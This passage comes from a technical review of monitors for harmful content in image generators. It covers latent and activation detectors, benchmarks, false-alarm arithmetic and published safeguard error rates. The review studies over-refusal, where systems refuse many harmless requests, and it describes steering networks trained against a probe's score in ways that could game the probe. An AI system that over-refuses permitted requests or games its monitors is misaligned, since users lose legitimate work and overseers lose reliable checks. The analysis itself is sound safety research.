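Some of their scores are also unreliable. Falconsai has a reported true-positive rate of 100% on all nine generators, and its precision always equals its accuracy, which means that it gave every picture the same label. On FLUX.2, that label must have been "safe", with "safe" counted as the category to detect. LlavaGuard had a true-positive rate of 0% and an accuracy of 55.01% on that generator, so all its correct answers must have been safe pictures, and at least 55.01% of the test set was safe. A classifier that flagged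 every picture would therefore have an accuracy below 45%, but Falconsai's was also 55.01%.

Swapped labels probably also explain the apparent near-tie on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where Falconsai has an F1 of 0.731 and FlowGuard 0.739. FlowGuard's scores imply that about 42% of those test pictures were harmful, so flagging every picture would give an F1 of about 0.60 and flagging none would give 0. Qwen3-VL has a similar problem on Stable Diffusion 3, where its precision is listed as 2% and its true-positive rate as 100%. Those figures are impossible together when roughly half the test pictures are harmful, but they would make sense if they had been exchanged.

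Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors at later steps, up to step 49, but still on the linear reconstructions. None of these tests measured how the output classifiers perform on finished, full-resolution pictures. The claimed F1 improvement of more than 30% is relative to classifiers working outside their intended conditions.

FlowGuard's own scores give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by detecting early. Its average F1 rose from 0.75 at the noisiest steps tested to 0.95 near the end of generation. A version trained only on finished images might do better still, since it would not also have to handle noise.

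Yang and colleagues report that the linear decoder cut decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory use by more than 97%. The 8.1 seconds seems high, though, given that Liu and colleagues measured less than half a second for decoding an SDXL picture. The saving in a typical system could be much smaller.

### InGuard

*InGuard*, published by Alibaba researchers in September 2026, comes closest to a matched comparison. For each of five recent generators, Wang and colleagues trained an output classifier and a latent detector with the same architecture on labelled sets of the same size. Neither detector reads activations. The latent detector takes the one-step estimate of the clean latent as input, so the experiment compares detection on an unfinished picture with detection on a finished one.

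#### The RevGen benchmark

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, RevGen, from real pictures collected from the internet. A vision-language model wrote prompts in English and Chinese that could recreate each picture. The test set contains 10,000 prompts covering pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The character prompts are ordinary prompts that a language model rewrote to include the characters. Wang and colleagues put all versions derived from one picture in the same set, either training or test, so that a detector could not score well by memorizing a scene.

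Depending on the generator, 30.5% to 76.9% of the pornography prompts produced a pornographic picture, compared with 3.2% to 16.5% of the matching I2P prompts. Treating every I2P prompt as harmful would therefore be even less accurate with these generators than with the older ones.

RevGen also includes near-boundary requests, some of which describe a character who merely resembles a protected one, such as a round blue robot animal that isn't Doraemon. The rules for gore are less suited to testing such cases because they label an image harmful if it shows any blood, even on the gloves of a surgeon at work. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a detector distinguishes bloody surgery from bloody violence.

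#### Latent detector and image classifier

Both detectors were ConvNeXt-Base networks, a standard type of image classifier. Because latents look nothing like photographs, Wang and colleagues gave the latent detector an extra stage of training before training it on the labelled examples. In this stage, they encoded ordinary photographs as latents and trained the detector to produce the same features from each latent as a fixed image network produced from the photograph.

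The table shows results with 50,000 training examples. The F1 gap is the image classifier's average score over the three categories minus the latent detector's.

| Generator | Steps completed at the check | F1 gap, in points | Harmless requests disturbed, image classifier | Harmless requests disturbed, latent detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 44% | 0.26 | 8.77% | 9.40% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 50% | 0.83 | 6.86% | 7.15% |
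| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 50% | 0.90 | 3.98% | 5.47% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 50% | 0.38 | 5.71% | 6.70% |
| InternVL-U | 45% | 1.71 | 7.30% | 7.82% |

The image classifier had a higher F1 score and interfered with fewer harmless requests on all five generators, but the differences were small. The one-step estimate made halfway through generation evidently contains nearly all the information this kind of classifier needs.

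Both detectors chose the more probable label, so their false-positive rates weren't matched. On Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector caught slightly more harmful cases than the image classifier (95.59% against 95.45%) but raised more false alarms, so their ranking could depend on the threshold. On FLUX.2 and InternVL-U, the image classifier caught more harmful cases and raised fewer false alarms. For InternVL-U, it caught 93.41% of harmful cases, compared with 90.94% for the latent detector.

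The image classifier's lead over the latent detector generally shrank with more training data. With 5,000 examples, the classifier led by 0.83 points on Z-Image-Turbo, 1.17 on FLUX.2 and 2.71 on InternVL-U. An operator with few labelled pictures would therefore lose more accuracy by checking early. The extra training stage helped most when examples were scarce. It raised the latent detector's F1 by 1.56 to 4.30 points with 5,000 examples and by 0.32 to 1.00 points with 50,000.

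The choice of architecture can reverse the result. When Wang and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt with a vision transformer of similar size on Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector scored 91.21% and the image classifier 90.75%. But only the latent detector had the extra training stage, without which it scored 84.98%. An image classifier with a comparable stage might also have improved, so these scores don't necessarily mean that latents are easier to classify.

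The test may also understate the value of the finished picture. The latent detector took inputs of 224 by 224, the network's usual size. If the image classifier did the same, the picture was shrunk from at least 1,024 pixels on each side, and small wounds or exposed body parts could have been lost. A classifier that also examined enlarged sections would make better use of the finished picture.

#### Reading the text embedding

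InGuard also has a classifier that uses the text embedding to grade each prompt for pornography and gore on scales from 0 to 5. Wang and colleagues compared this classifier with two external prompt filters, mE5 and mBERT, which use their own, smaller language encoders.

The classifier on the embedding was more accurate in every category and for every generator. For pornography, it assigned the correct grade 93.0% to 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% for mE5 and 89.2% for mBERT. It raised false alarms on 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, while mE5 did so on 8.0% and mBERT on 13.1%. It also added fewer than 16 million parameters, because the generator had already encoded the prompt. It was probably more accurate because current generators use large language models as text encoders. An external filter built on an equally large model might do as well, but it would have to encode the prompt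 again.

The same benchmark shows that a prompt is a poor predictor of an individual picture. On Z-Image-Turbo, the embedding classifier flagged 98.8% of the requests that produced a harmful picture, but also 39.3% of those that produced a safe one. This false-positive rate ranged from 34.9% to 46.8% across the five generators. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier to grade prompts rather than predict pictures, and a higher threshold would reduce these errors, but 39.3% is still far above the image classifier's 8.8%.

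#### The saving from stopping early

The latent detector saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps on the requests it stops. Harmless requests still run to the end, so the average saving depends on how many requests are harmful. If the monitor stops a share $q$ of all requests after a fraction $f$ of the steps, the average saving is

$$q\,(1-f) .$$

Stopping half of all requests halfway, as might roughly happen on RevGen, would save 25% of denoising computation. If an operator stopped only 1% of requests halfway, the saving would be 0.5%, before subtracting the computation used to run the monitor on every request. Wang and colleagues state that their figures count denoising steps on stopped requests, not total running time.

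An operator could also use both detectors. The latent detector's threshold would be high enough to make false alarms rare, so it would stop only the clearest cases, and the output classifier would check every finished image. This would save less computation than stopping more requests early, but the latent detector would not have to catch every case.

#### The whole systems

The most striking results in *InGuard* come from comparing two complete systems. The conventional system uses mE5 to block prompts, then checks the finished image. InGuard blocks the worst prompts, edits the embeddings of other risky ones, and checks the latent partway through generation.

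The editing step, called SAGE, tries to return a safe picture instead of a refusal. It replaces each word or word fragment of the prompt in turn to estimate which ones carry the unwanted concept. It then mixes each original vector $p_i$ with a version $\hat p_i$ from which it has removed the directions of listed concepts such as "corpse":

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat p_i .$$

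The weight $\gamma_i$ is close to 1 for the fragments that seem most responsible and close to 0 for the others. Among flagged prompts that had produced harmful pictures, this weighting made 29.9% of the pictures safe on HunyuanImage-2.1 and 67.6% on FLUX.2, so the latent detector still has many harmful pictures to catch.

| Generator | Safe outcomes, conventional | Safe outcomes, InGuard | Harmless requests disturbed, conventional | Harmless requests disturbed, InGuard |
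|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.18% | 98.23% | 9.93% | 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 98.76% | 98.78% | 10.63% | 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 97.90% | 97.90% | 9.33% | 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 97.02% | 98.59% | 10.05% | 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 97.86% | 98.15% | 9.45% | 3.14% |

InGuard was about as safe as the conventional system, with blocked requests counted as safe outcomes, and it disturbed far fewer harmless requests. A request is harmless if its prompt and original picture are both safe, and the system disturbs it by blocking it or noticeably changing what the picture shows. The latent detector can't account for InGuard's advantage, because when tested alone it disturbed slightly more harmless requests than the image classifier did.

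The prompt thresholds explain at least part of the difference. The conventional system blocks pornography prompts from grade 3, which covers lingerie and see-through clothing, while InGuard blocks them only at grade 5, which covers sexual acts and full nudity. Ordinary swimwear is grade 2. If a classifier mistakenly rates a swimwear prompt as grade 3, the conventional system refuses it, but InGuard only edits the embedding, and the user may still get the intended picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete systems without matching thresholds, and that the results don't separate the effects of the components.

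The figures for separate detectors and whole systems can't be compared directly either. On Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector alone disturbed 9.40% of harmless requests, but the complete system, which includes that detector, disturbed only 2.63%. The complete system's rate was lower on all five generators. The most likely explanation is that the tests of single detectors also counted risky prompts that happened to produce safe pictures, while the system test left them out.

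Most of the disturbance in the conventional system probably comes from its prompt filter. With similar thresholds, mE5 alone raised false alarms on 8.0% of harmless prompts, close to the whole system's 9.3% to 10.6%. One alternative is to use only the image classifier. On Z-Image-Turbo, 49.03% of requests produce harmful pictures without any safeguard, and the image classifier catches 95.45% of harmful cases. If that catch rate applies to all the harmful pictures, about 2.2% of requests would still end in one, for a safety rate of 97.8%. The same calculation gives 97.9% for Qwen-Image-2512, 96.6% for InternVL-U and 96.2% for FLUX.2.

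These estimates are 0.5 to 2.4 points below InGuard's safety rates, and the system would probably interfere with far fewer harmless requests than the conventional one. Wang and colleagues didn't include this configuration in their system comparison. Testing it would show how much of InGuard's advantage remains against an output classifier without a strict prompt filter in front of it.

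## Where internal monitors fail

Most studies test internal monitors on requests for nudity or gore mixed with ordinary captions, using the same generator that supplied the training data. Accuracy can drop when any of these conditions changes. Internal monitors, like other detectors, also miss some prompts written to defeat safeguards.

### False alarms on near-boundary requests

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, a large test of harmless requests that look harmful. For most categories, they started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into requests for pictures. The same model then removed any prompt it judged harmful. People checked samples from each category and agreed that more than 92% of the prompts labelled harmless were harmless. Finally, Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B,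 often refused. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft.

The full set has 4,600 prompts in nine categories, including sexual content, violence, privacy and copyright. A smaller version, OVERT-mini, has 200 prompts per category, or 1,800 in total. Li and colleagues used 200 of these to adapt the trainable detectors, then tested every detector on the other 1,600. The detectors included DAG, which looks for harmful concepts in the generator's attention maps, and GuardT2I, which translates the text embedding back into words.

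| Detector | What it reads | Harmless requests flagged, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Harmless requests flagged, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues | Activations | 5.27% | 8.25% |
| DAG | Attention maps | 7.78% | 8.11% |
| In-Generation Detection | Predicted noise | 15.78% | 16.24% |
| Latent Guard | Text embedding | 16.38% | 14.20% |
| Wukong | Activations | 20.38% | 18.21% |
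| GuardT2I | Text embedding | 32.50% | 26.13% |
| Text classifier | Words | 38.43% | 38.43% |

The two best detectors read the generator's internal numbers, but so does Wukong, which did worse than Latent Guard. DAG's low false-positive rates are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags few prompts will also raise few false alarms. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, with thresholds that allowed 5% false positives, DAG caught only 49% of harmful prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 60% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The OVERT comparison lists only false-positive rates, so it doesn't show whether adaptation made any of the detectors miss more harmful requests.

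Adaptation probably helped a lot, because the 200 examples came from the same procedure as the test prompts. An operator can't collect examples of every kind of near-boundary request in advance, but can add them as users complain. The training data for the latent detector in *InGuard* also included borderline pictures, such as suggestive but non-explicit scenes and mild violence.

False alarm rates may be much higher in some categories than the averages. A detector for nudity or violence is unlikely to flag a request for James Bond's driving record, which is one of OVERT's privacy prompts. If the 1,600 prompts were spread evenly over the nine categories and every false alarm fell on sexual content or violence, the rate in those two categories would be about 24% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 37% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This is an extreme case, but Cheng and colleagues found a similar imbalance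 in a commercial system. At its strictest setting, FLUX1.1-Pro, which checks finished pictures, refused 86.5% of the harmless violence prompts and only 3.0% of the harmless copyright prompts.

Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because OVERT labels the prompts rather than the pictures. Cheng and colleagues ran its harmless prompts through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and a majority vote of three vision-language models classified 10.8% of the pictures as harmful.

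Cheng and colleagues also had Gemini reword the harmless prompts before submitting them. For prompts that resembled illegal activities, this cut refusals by the web version of DALL-E 3 from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so users would often have received a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

### How rare harms make most alarms false

Test sets often contain as many harmful requests as harmless ones. In real use, harmful requests may be rare, and then even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, $T$ is the true-positive rate and $F$ is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

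$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F} .$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful. The detector by Li and colleagues catches 94.5% of harmful prompts on average at a false-positive rate of 5%, so it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 harmful requests. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 16% of its flags would be correct, compared with 95% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, under 2% of its flags would be correct.

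For half the flags to be correct when 1% of requests are harmful, the operator would have to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.95% without losing any true positives. Setting such a strict threshold takes many harmless examples. Under the calibration rule that Li and colleagues use, the smallest value of $p_{\text{safe}}$ with $n$ examples is $1/(n+1)$, so their 200 examples can't guarantee a false-positive rate below about 0.5%. A guarantee of 0.1% would need at least 999 examples.

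The same arithmetic applies to output classifiers, but a false alarm from an internal monitor is harder to review because generation stops before there is a picture. One remedy is to let flagged requests finish and send the pictures to an output classifier. If the classifier caught 95% of the harmful pictures and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, about 90 correct flags and 25 false ones would remain, raising precision to 78%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a red curtain may fool both. Letting flagged requests finish also uses the computation that stopping early would have saved.

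### Harms that depend on more than the picture

A detector can find blood because blood is visible in the picture. Other harms depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether a person agreed to appear or whether a headline is true. The same activations can therefore produce a picture that is harmful in one case and harmless in another, and a detector that reads only those activations cannot distinguish the two cases.

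#### Real people and hateful uses

A monitor could probably learn to recognise a famous face, much as InGuard's latent detector recognises five cartoon characters. But the face doesn't show whether the person consented, and a private person wouldn't be on any list of faces to recognise.

*OVERT* includes harmful and harmless prompts about individuals' sensitive information, though it doesn't test consent. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 10.0% of the harmful prompts and 14.5% of the harmless ones, so its refusals didn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The version of DALL-E 3 for software developers, which adds a text filter built on a language model, refused 55.0% of the harmful prompts and 7.5% of the harmless ones. The companies' different policies may partly explain the gap, but it suggests that this kind of harm is easier to detect from the words of a request than from the picture.

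Hateful pictures raise a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues note that a picture made for a discriminatory purpose may look harmless without its prompt, so they gave their graders both. Even with a text filter, the developer version of DALL-E 3 refused only 16.0% of the discriminatory prompts, compared with 11.0% of the harmless ones. Someone can also request an ordinary picture of a religious ceremony, download it and add a hateful caption. The prompt is then harmless too, and nothing inside the generator indicates how the person will use the picture. *InGuard* does not test for hate or privacy, which its conclusion lists as future work.

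#### False claims presented as evidence

In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial image generators would fabricate evidence. They compiled 1,000 false claims about real people, organisations and events, and five people checked the claims. They then requested images of each claim in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a television news frame, an official document and a phone alert. Separately, they asked the models whether the claims were true.

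| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Plain requests that produced the false evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when asked, but illustrated most of them anyway. A detector for visual concepts wouldn't distinguish these images from accurate ones, because a newspaper page has columns, photographs and large type whether its headline is true or false.

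A probe on the text embedding might detect claims that the text encoder represents as false. Ye and colleagues tested the generators only from the outside, so their results don't show whether this would work. Even if it did, the probe would be unreliable for events after the encoder's training. Ye and colleagues' own remedy makes the model check the claim before drawing. That is the right thing to check, but an operator would also need to allow satire, fiction and lessons about misinformation.

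#### Offensive words drawn in a picture

Newer generators can draw legible text, including insults and slurs. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built ToxicBench, a benchmark made from prompts that ask for pictures containing such words. They tested two detectors designed for harmful scenes and a third method that extracts the text from the picture and passes it to Detoxify, a classifier for offensive language.

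| Generator | Multi-headed scene detector | Stable Diffusion's safety checker | Text extraction and Detoxify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Detoxify flagged all of the offensive words in the prompts but missed many of them in the images, because the generators misspelled them slightly. Text extraction fails on these misspellings, but people can usually still read the words. Some of SDXL's text may have been too garbled to offend anyone, so the low detection rates for its images probably overstate the problem.

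A prompt filter isn't a full solution either. The word "penetrating" is ordinary in a prompt for a picture about computer security but can be a sexual reference in a different scene, so the detector needs information about both the word and its context.

Early monitoring is likely to struggle with text in images because letters are fine detail, which forms late in generation. Before the letters form, a monitor would mostly be detecting the prompt. Earlier research identified a few attention layers that are mainly responsible for drawing text, and these are a promising place to look. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues fine-tuned those layers instead of monitoring the generator. They trained on pairs of pictures that differed only in one word, so that a prompt with an offensive word would produce a picture with a harmless one. Unlike a filter, this change stays in place when someone downloads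 the model.

AURA, an existing method that weakens individual neurons that respond to toxic language, was much less selective. When Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3's text encoder, it mostly made the generator worse at drawing text of any kind. On their measure of spelling changes, the error rose by 2.56 for offensive words and by 2.20 for harmless ones.

### Conflicts between safety directions

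A deployed system has to handle several kinds of harm at once, and *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards for different harms can interfere with each other. The researchers studied Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generator away from a list of unwanted concepts. At each denoising step, the network makes an extra noise prediction with the list as its prompt, and the method pushes the picture away from the direction the list adds, like classifier-free guidance in reverse. Operators usually put every harm into one list, which produces a single direction. The researchers compared this with shorter lists on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones. The table gives the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged as harmful.

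| Concepts to steer away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Adding more harms to Safe Latent Diffusion's list made its protection against sexual content much weaker. A simplified example shows how combining directions can cause this. If the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.2, 0.4), which has only a fifth of the original strength along the first direction. Safe Latent Diffusion combines words in a prompt instead of averaging vectors, but Xiang and colleagues found that its combined direction also retained relatively little of the direction for sexual content.

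The weakening also appears in other settings. According to the supplement to *When Safety Collides*, switching from the sexual-content list to the full list raised the share of harmful images on sexual prompts from 7.8% to 18.2% on Stable Diffusion 3. With SAFREE, which edits the text embedding, the share rose from 32.6% to 63.0%.

The evidence that steering away from one harm increases another is weaker. Steering away from hate raised the share of harmful pictures on sexual prompts by 5.2 percentage points, or 26 pictures out of 500. The increase was only 0.2 points with a more detailed list of keywords, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the share fell by 0.8 points. The safer conclusion is that steering away from hate does almost nothing to prevent sexual pictures.

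Xiang and colleagues instead compute a separate direction for each category. At each step, their method steers away only from the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the change that the user's prompt makes in the predicted noise. On the T2VSafetyBench benchmark, this reduced the harmful share from 25.2% to 9.8%. But when synonyms replaced the standard keywords, the share was 14.8% with the older method and 10.6% with the new one, so much of the original problem came from the choice of keywords. The new method also needs a separate noise prediction for each of the seven categories at every step, while the older method needs only one for the whole list.

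Monitors can avoid this kind of cancellation by using a separate detector for each harm, as Li and colleagues do. A high nudity score then triggers an alarm whatever the hate score is. However, each added detector can raise more false alarms. If seven detectors each flagged 5% of harmless requests and made unrelated mistakes, together they would flag about 30%. To guarantee a total of at most 5%, the operator would have to limit each detector to about 0.7%, and the detectors would then miss more harmful requests.

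When a prompt involves several harms, *InGuard* removes the concepts for all of them from the text embedding, but the highest-priority harm determines the sensitivity setting. Pornography ranks first, then gore, then protected characters. The classifier also assigns at most one protected character to each prompt, so if a prompt asked for both Elsa and SpongeBob, *InGuard* would edit out only one of them. The latent detector could still stop the image later.

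### Fine-tuning or replacing the generator

A detector trained on a network's activations depends on how that network arranges them. The rotation experiment on AlexNet showed that a network can work almost as well after its activations are mixed in a completely different way. A detector trained on the old arrangement would then compute meaningless scores, and if the new layer had the same number of units, the software would run without an error message.

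Fine-tuning usually changes a network much less than this, so an old detector might lose only some accuracy. But a fine-tuned generator may also switch to another of its several routes for drawing a familiar concept. A detector on the latent should be less sensitive to fine-tuning if the developer keeps the same autoencoder, because the latent's format stays the same.

Researchers generally avoid the problem by training a new detector for each generator, as in InGuard and the work of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also found that the most informative layer varied between generators and harms. Yang and colleagues' FlowGuard reuses one detector, but it missed about a third of harmful pictures on two unfamiliar generators. These tests involve different generators, so they don't measure how much accuracy a detector loses when a developer fine-tunes the generator it was built for.

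Refitting a detector can take anywhere from minutes to weeks. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, running the 600 examples their detector needs for one kind of harm takes about 8 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4 hours on Z-Image. InGuard's latent detector trains on up to 50,000 generated examples. Generating these one at a time on one H20 processor would take about 69 hours with Z-Image-Turbo and 16 days with HunyuanImage-2.1. Using only 5,000 would cut the time to a tenth, but on Z-Image-Turbo it would lower the average F1 from 92.87% to 90.18%.

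After any change to the generator, an operator could first run the old detector on a few hundred known requests. These should include harmful ones, because a detector that has stopped working may flag nothing, which would look like an excellent result on harmless requests.

### Training on the monitor's score

A monitor's score can also serve as a training signal. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a probe to detect harm in the one-step estimate of the clean latent, then, with the generator frozen, rewards a small steering network for lowering the probe's score.

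The probe is a convolutional network with about 400,000 parameters. Its training labels came from two existing detectors, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model, which judged decoded versions of the same estimates. The probe imitates their combined score without the cost of decoding. Every few steps, the steering network chooses a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1 and changes the predicted noise:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - \kappa\,a_t\,d_t .$$

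Here $d_t$ is a direction associated with unsafe content, limited to the parts that the user's prompt also pushes towards, and $\kappa$ is a fixed scale. The reward at each of these steps is roughly

$$r_t = \lambda_t\,(\hat s_{\text{before}} - \hat s_{\text{after}}) - \text{penalties},$$

where $\hat s$ is the probe's score and the penalties discourage strong interventions and large changes to the latent. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the steering network earns $0.3\,\lambda_t$ before penalties. A final reward depends on the finished picture's appearance, its match to the prompt, and its score from the two original detectors.

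Training an image model to lower a probe's score may reduce the score more than it reduces harm. Suppose a probe relies too heavily on the colour red to detect blood. The model could then earn a reward by turning a wound grey, although the picture would still be gory. Ordinary users would rarely find this weakness, but reinforcement learning favours any change that raises the reward. After such training, a low score from the same probe is weaker evidence that a picture is safe.

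Han and Lee's design limits this risk. The steering network controls only one number at a time, along a direction it doesn't set, so it has few ways to exploit the probe. Retraining all of a generator's weights with the same reward would create many more. The final reward also uses the two full detectors, so exploiting the probe alone isn't enough to reach the maximum.

Han and Lee checked their results with Q16, a detector not used in training. On ordinary I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Q16 classified 43% of the pictures as harmful without steering and 20% with it. The detectors used in training gave 41% and 21%. The similar improvement under Q16 is good evidence that training did more than exploit the original detectors' mistakes. Removing the probe's step-by-step reward raised the harmful share from 19% to 31%, so the probe evidently helped.

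The advantage over other methods is less certain. Under Q16, SAFREE left 23% of pictures harmful, only three points more than Han and Lee's method. Han and Lee also report two different results for their method under the training detectors, 21% in the main comparison and 19% in the test of its components. That two-point difference is nearly as large as the method's lead over SAFREE.

The probe did slightly worse on generations that the trained network had steered. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94, and the share of harmful cases it missed rose from 4% to 6%. This could mean that training had begun to exploit the probe's weaknesses, but it could also reflect unfamiliar latents, since the probe had learned only from unsteered generations.

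This test measures agreement with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation model, so it can't reveal mistakes the probe shares with them. Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe may miss harms those detectors cover poorly. A stronger check would be to have people grade sample images at intervals during training. If the probe's score kept falling after the human-judged rate of harm had levelled off, the steering network would be exploiting the probe. For the same reason, an operator should monitor the finished system with a detector that wasn't used in its training.

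## What deployed image generators disclose about their safeguards

OpenAI publishes system cards that describe the risks and safeguards of its image generators. The cards from March 2025 and September 2026 describe checks on the request and on the finished picture, but mention no detector that reads activations or latents. They also give error rates, which few companies publish.

### The checks around GPT-4o's pictures

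According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the chat model is the first safeguard, because it can refuse to start image generation. If the chat model proceeds, text and image classifiers check the request, including any uploaded pictures, and can block the generator. After generation, classifiers check the picture for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a multimodal reasoning model that OpenAI trained for the task checks it against the company's content policies.

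OpenAI tested these safeguards on conversations in which outside testers tried to get past them, on machine-written conversations, and on prompts meant to reflect real use. It also repeated each test with the chat model's refusals left out. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

| Test set | Chat model can refuse | Unsafe output | Allowed requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Outside testers | No | 4.5% | 5.9% |
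| Outside testers | Yes | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Machine-written | No | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Machine-written | Yes | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | No | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Realistic prompts | Yes | 6.8% | 0.7% |

In the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals lowered the rate of unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised the rate of mistaken refusals by 8.5 points. Both changes were larger for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and mistaken refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Requests close to the limit of what is allowed are common in that category because OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic or fictional scenes.

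Oddly, the realistic prompts produced more unsafe output than the adversarial ones, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. OpenAI chose the prompts to cover its safety categories, so the 7% figure is not the share of all ChatGPT pictures that broke the rules. OpenAI also doesn't report how many requests in each set were harmful, so these rates can't be converted into the true-positive and false-positive rates used in the research on monitors.

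OpenAI gives more detail about one classifier, which checks uploaded photographs for realistic children. At launch, users could not edit photographs that contained them. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97% of the realistic children, but only 80% of the images it labelled as showing a realistic child did show one. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, and it correctly labelled only 77.6% of the realistic adults.

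### ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, with much the same arrangement of safeguards. A language model now checks each request before it reaches the generator, which safety classifiers did in *ChatGPT Images 2.0* a few months earlier. A safety reasoning model then checks all the text and pictures going into the generator, and later the final image.

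OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. These are some of the results for Sunburst:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

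Flare showed an unsafe picture for 1.41% of the prompts, and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. None of the differences in this rate between the new models and the old one was statistically significant.

More than three-quarters of these prompts produced safe pictures, although OpenAI wrote them to produce unsafe ones. As with I2P, a study that counted every such prompt as harmful would mislabel most of the pictures.

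The table also puts a ceiling on how well the blocking works. If $B$ is the share of prompts blocked and $U$ the share that ended in an unsafe picture, then

$$\text{share of unsafe pictures stopped} \le \frac{B}{B+U} ,$$

provided the labels are right. The true share may be lower because some blocked prompts would have given a safe picture anyway. For Sunburst the ceiling is 95% over all prompts, 99% for sexual content and 78% for wrongdoing. Wrongdoing is presumably harder because the harm often lies in what a picture explains or enables, more than in how it looks.

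The 2026 card doesn't report a rate of mistaken refusals, so readers can't tell whether Sunburst's 1.09% comes from better detection or from blocking more. A system that blocked everything would score zero. Readers also can't compare the figure with the 2.9% from 2025, because the test prompts differ.

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of the next version, puts usage at 4 billion pictures a week. At that scale, even a 0.1% false-positive rate would wrongly block about 4 million pictures a week.

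In *InGuard*, the latent detector nearly matched an image classifier of about 89 million parameters. OpenAI checks the final picture with a multimodal reasoning model, which is probably much harder to match, especially where the policy depends on context. Such a model also takes a lot of compute, so stopping a request early would avoid running that check as well as the rest of the image generation.

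OpenAI also uses the same reasoning model to screen inputs and outputs for dangerous biological instructions, which a generator might write into a picture. It does so even though the image models stayed below its threshold for high risk when it tested them by asking them to draw both their reasoning and their answer to a question. OpenAI describes the monitor's precision and recall as comparable to those of its text safeguards but gives no numbers.

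### An unusually detailed classifier card

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate model card for its CSAM image classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that developers of such classifiers have usually disclosed very little. The card reports performance by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

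An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other companies' classifiers, but nobody can check until those companies publish figures. An internal monitor trained on labels from a classifier like this one could reproduce its errors.

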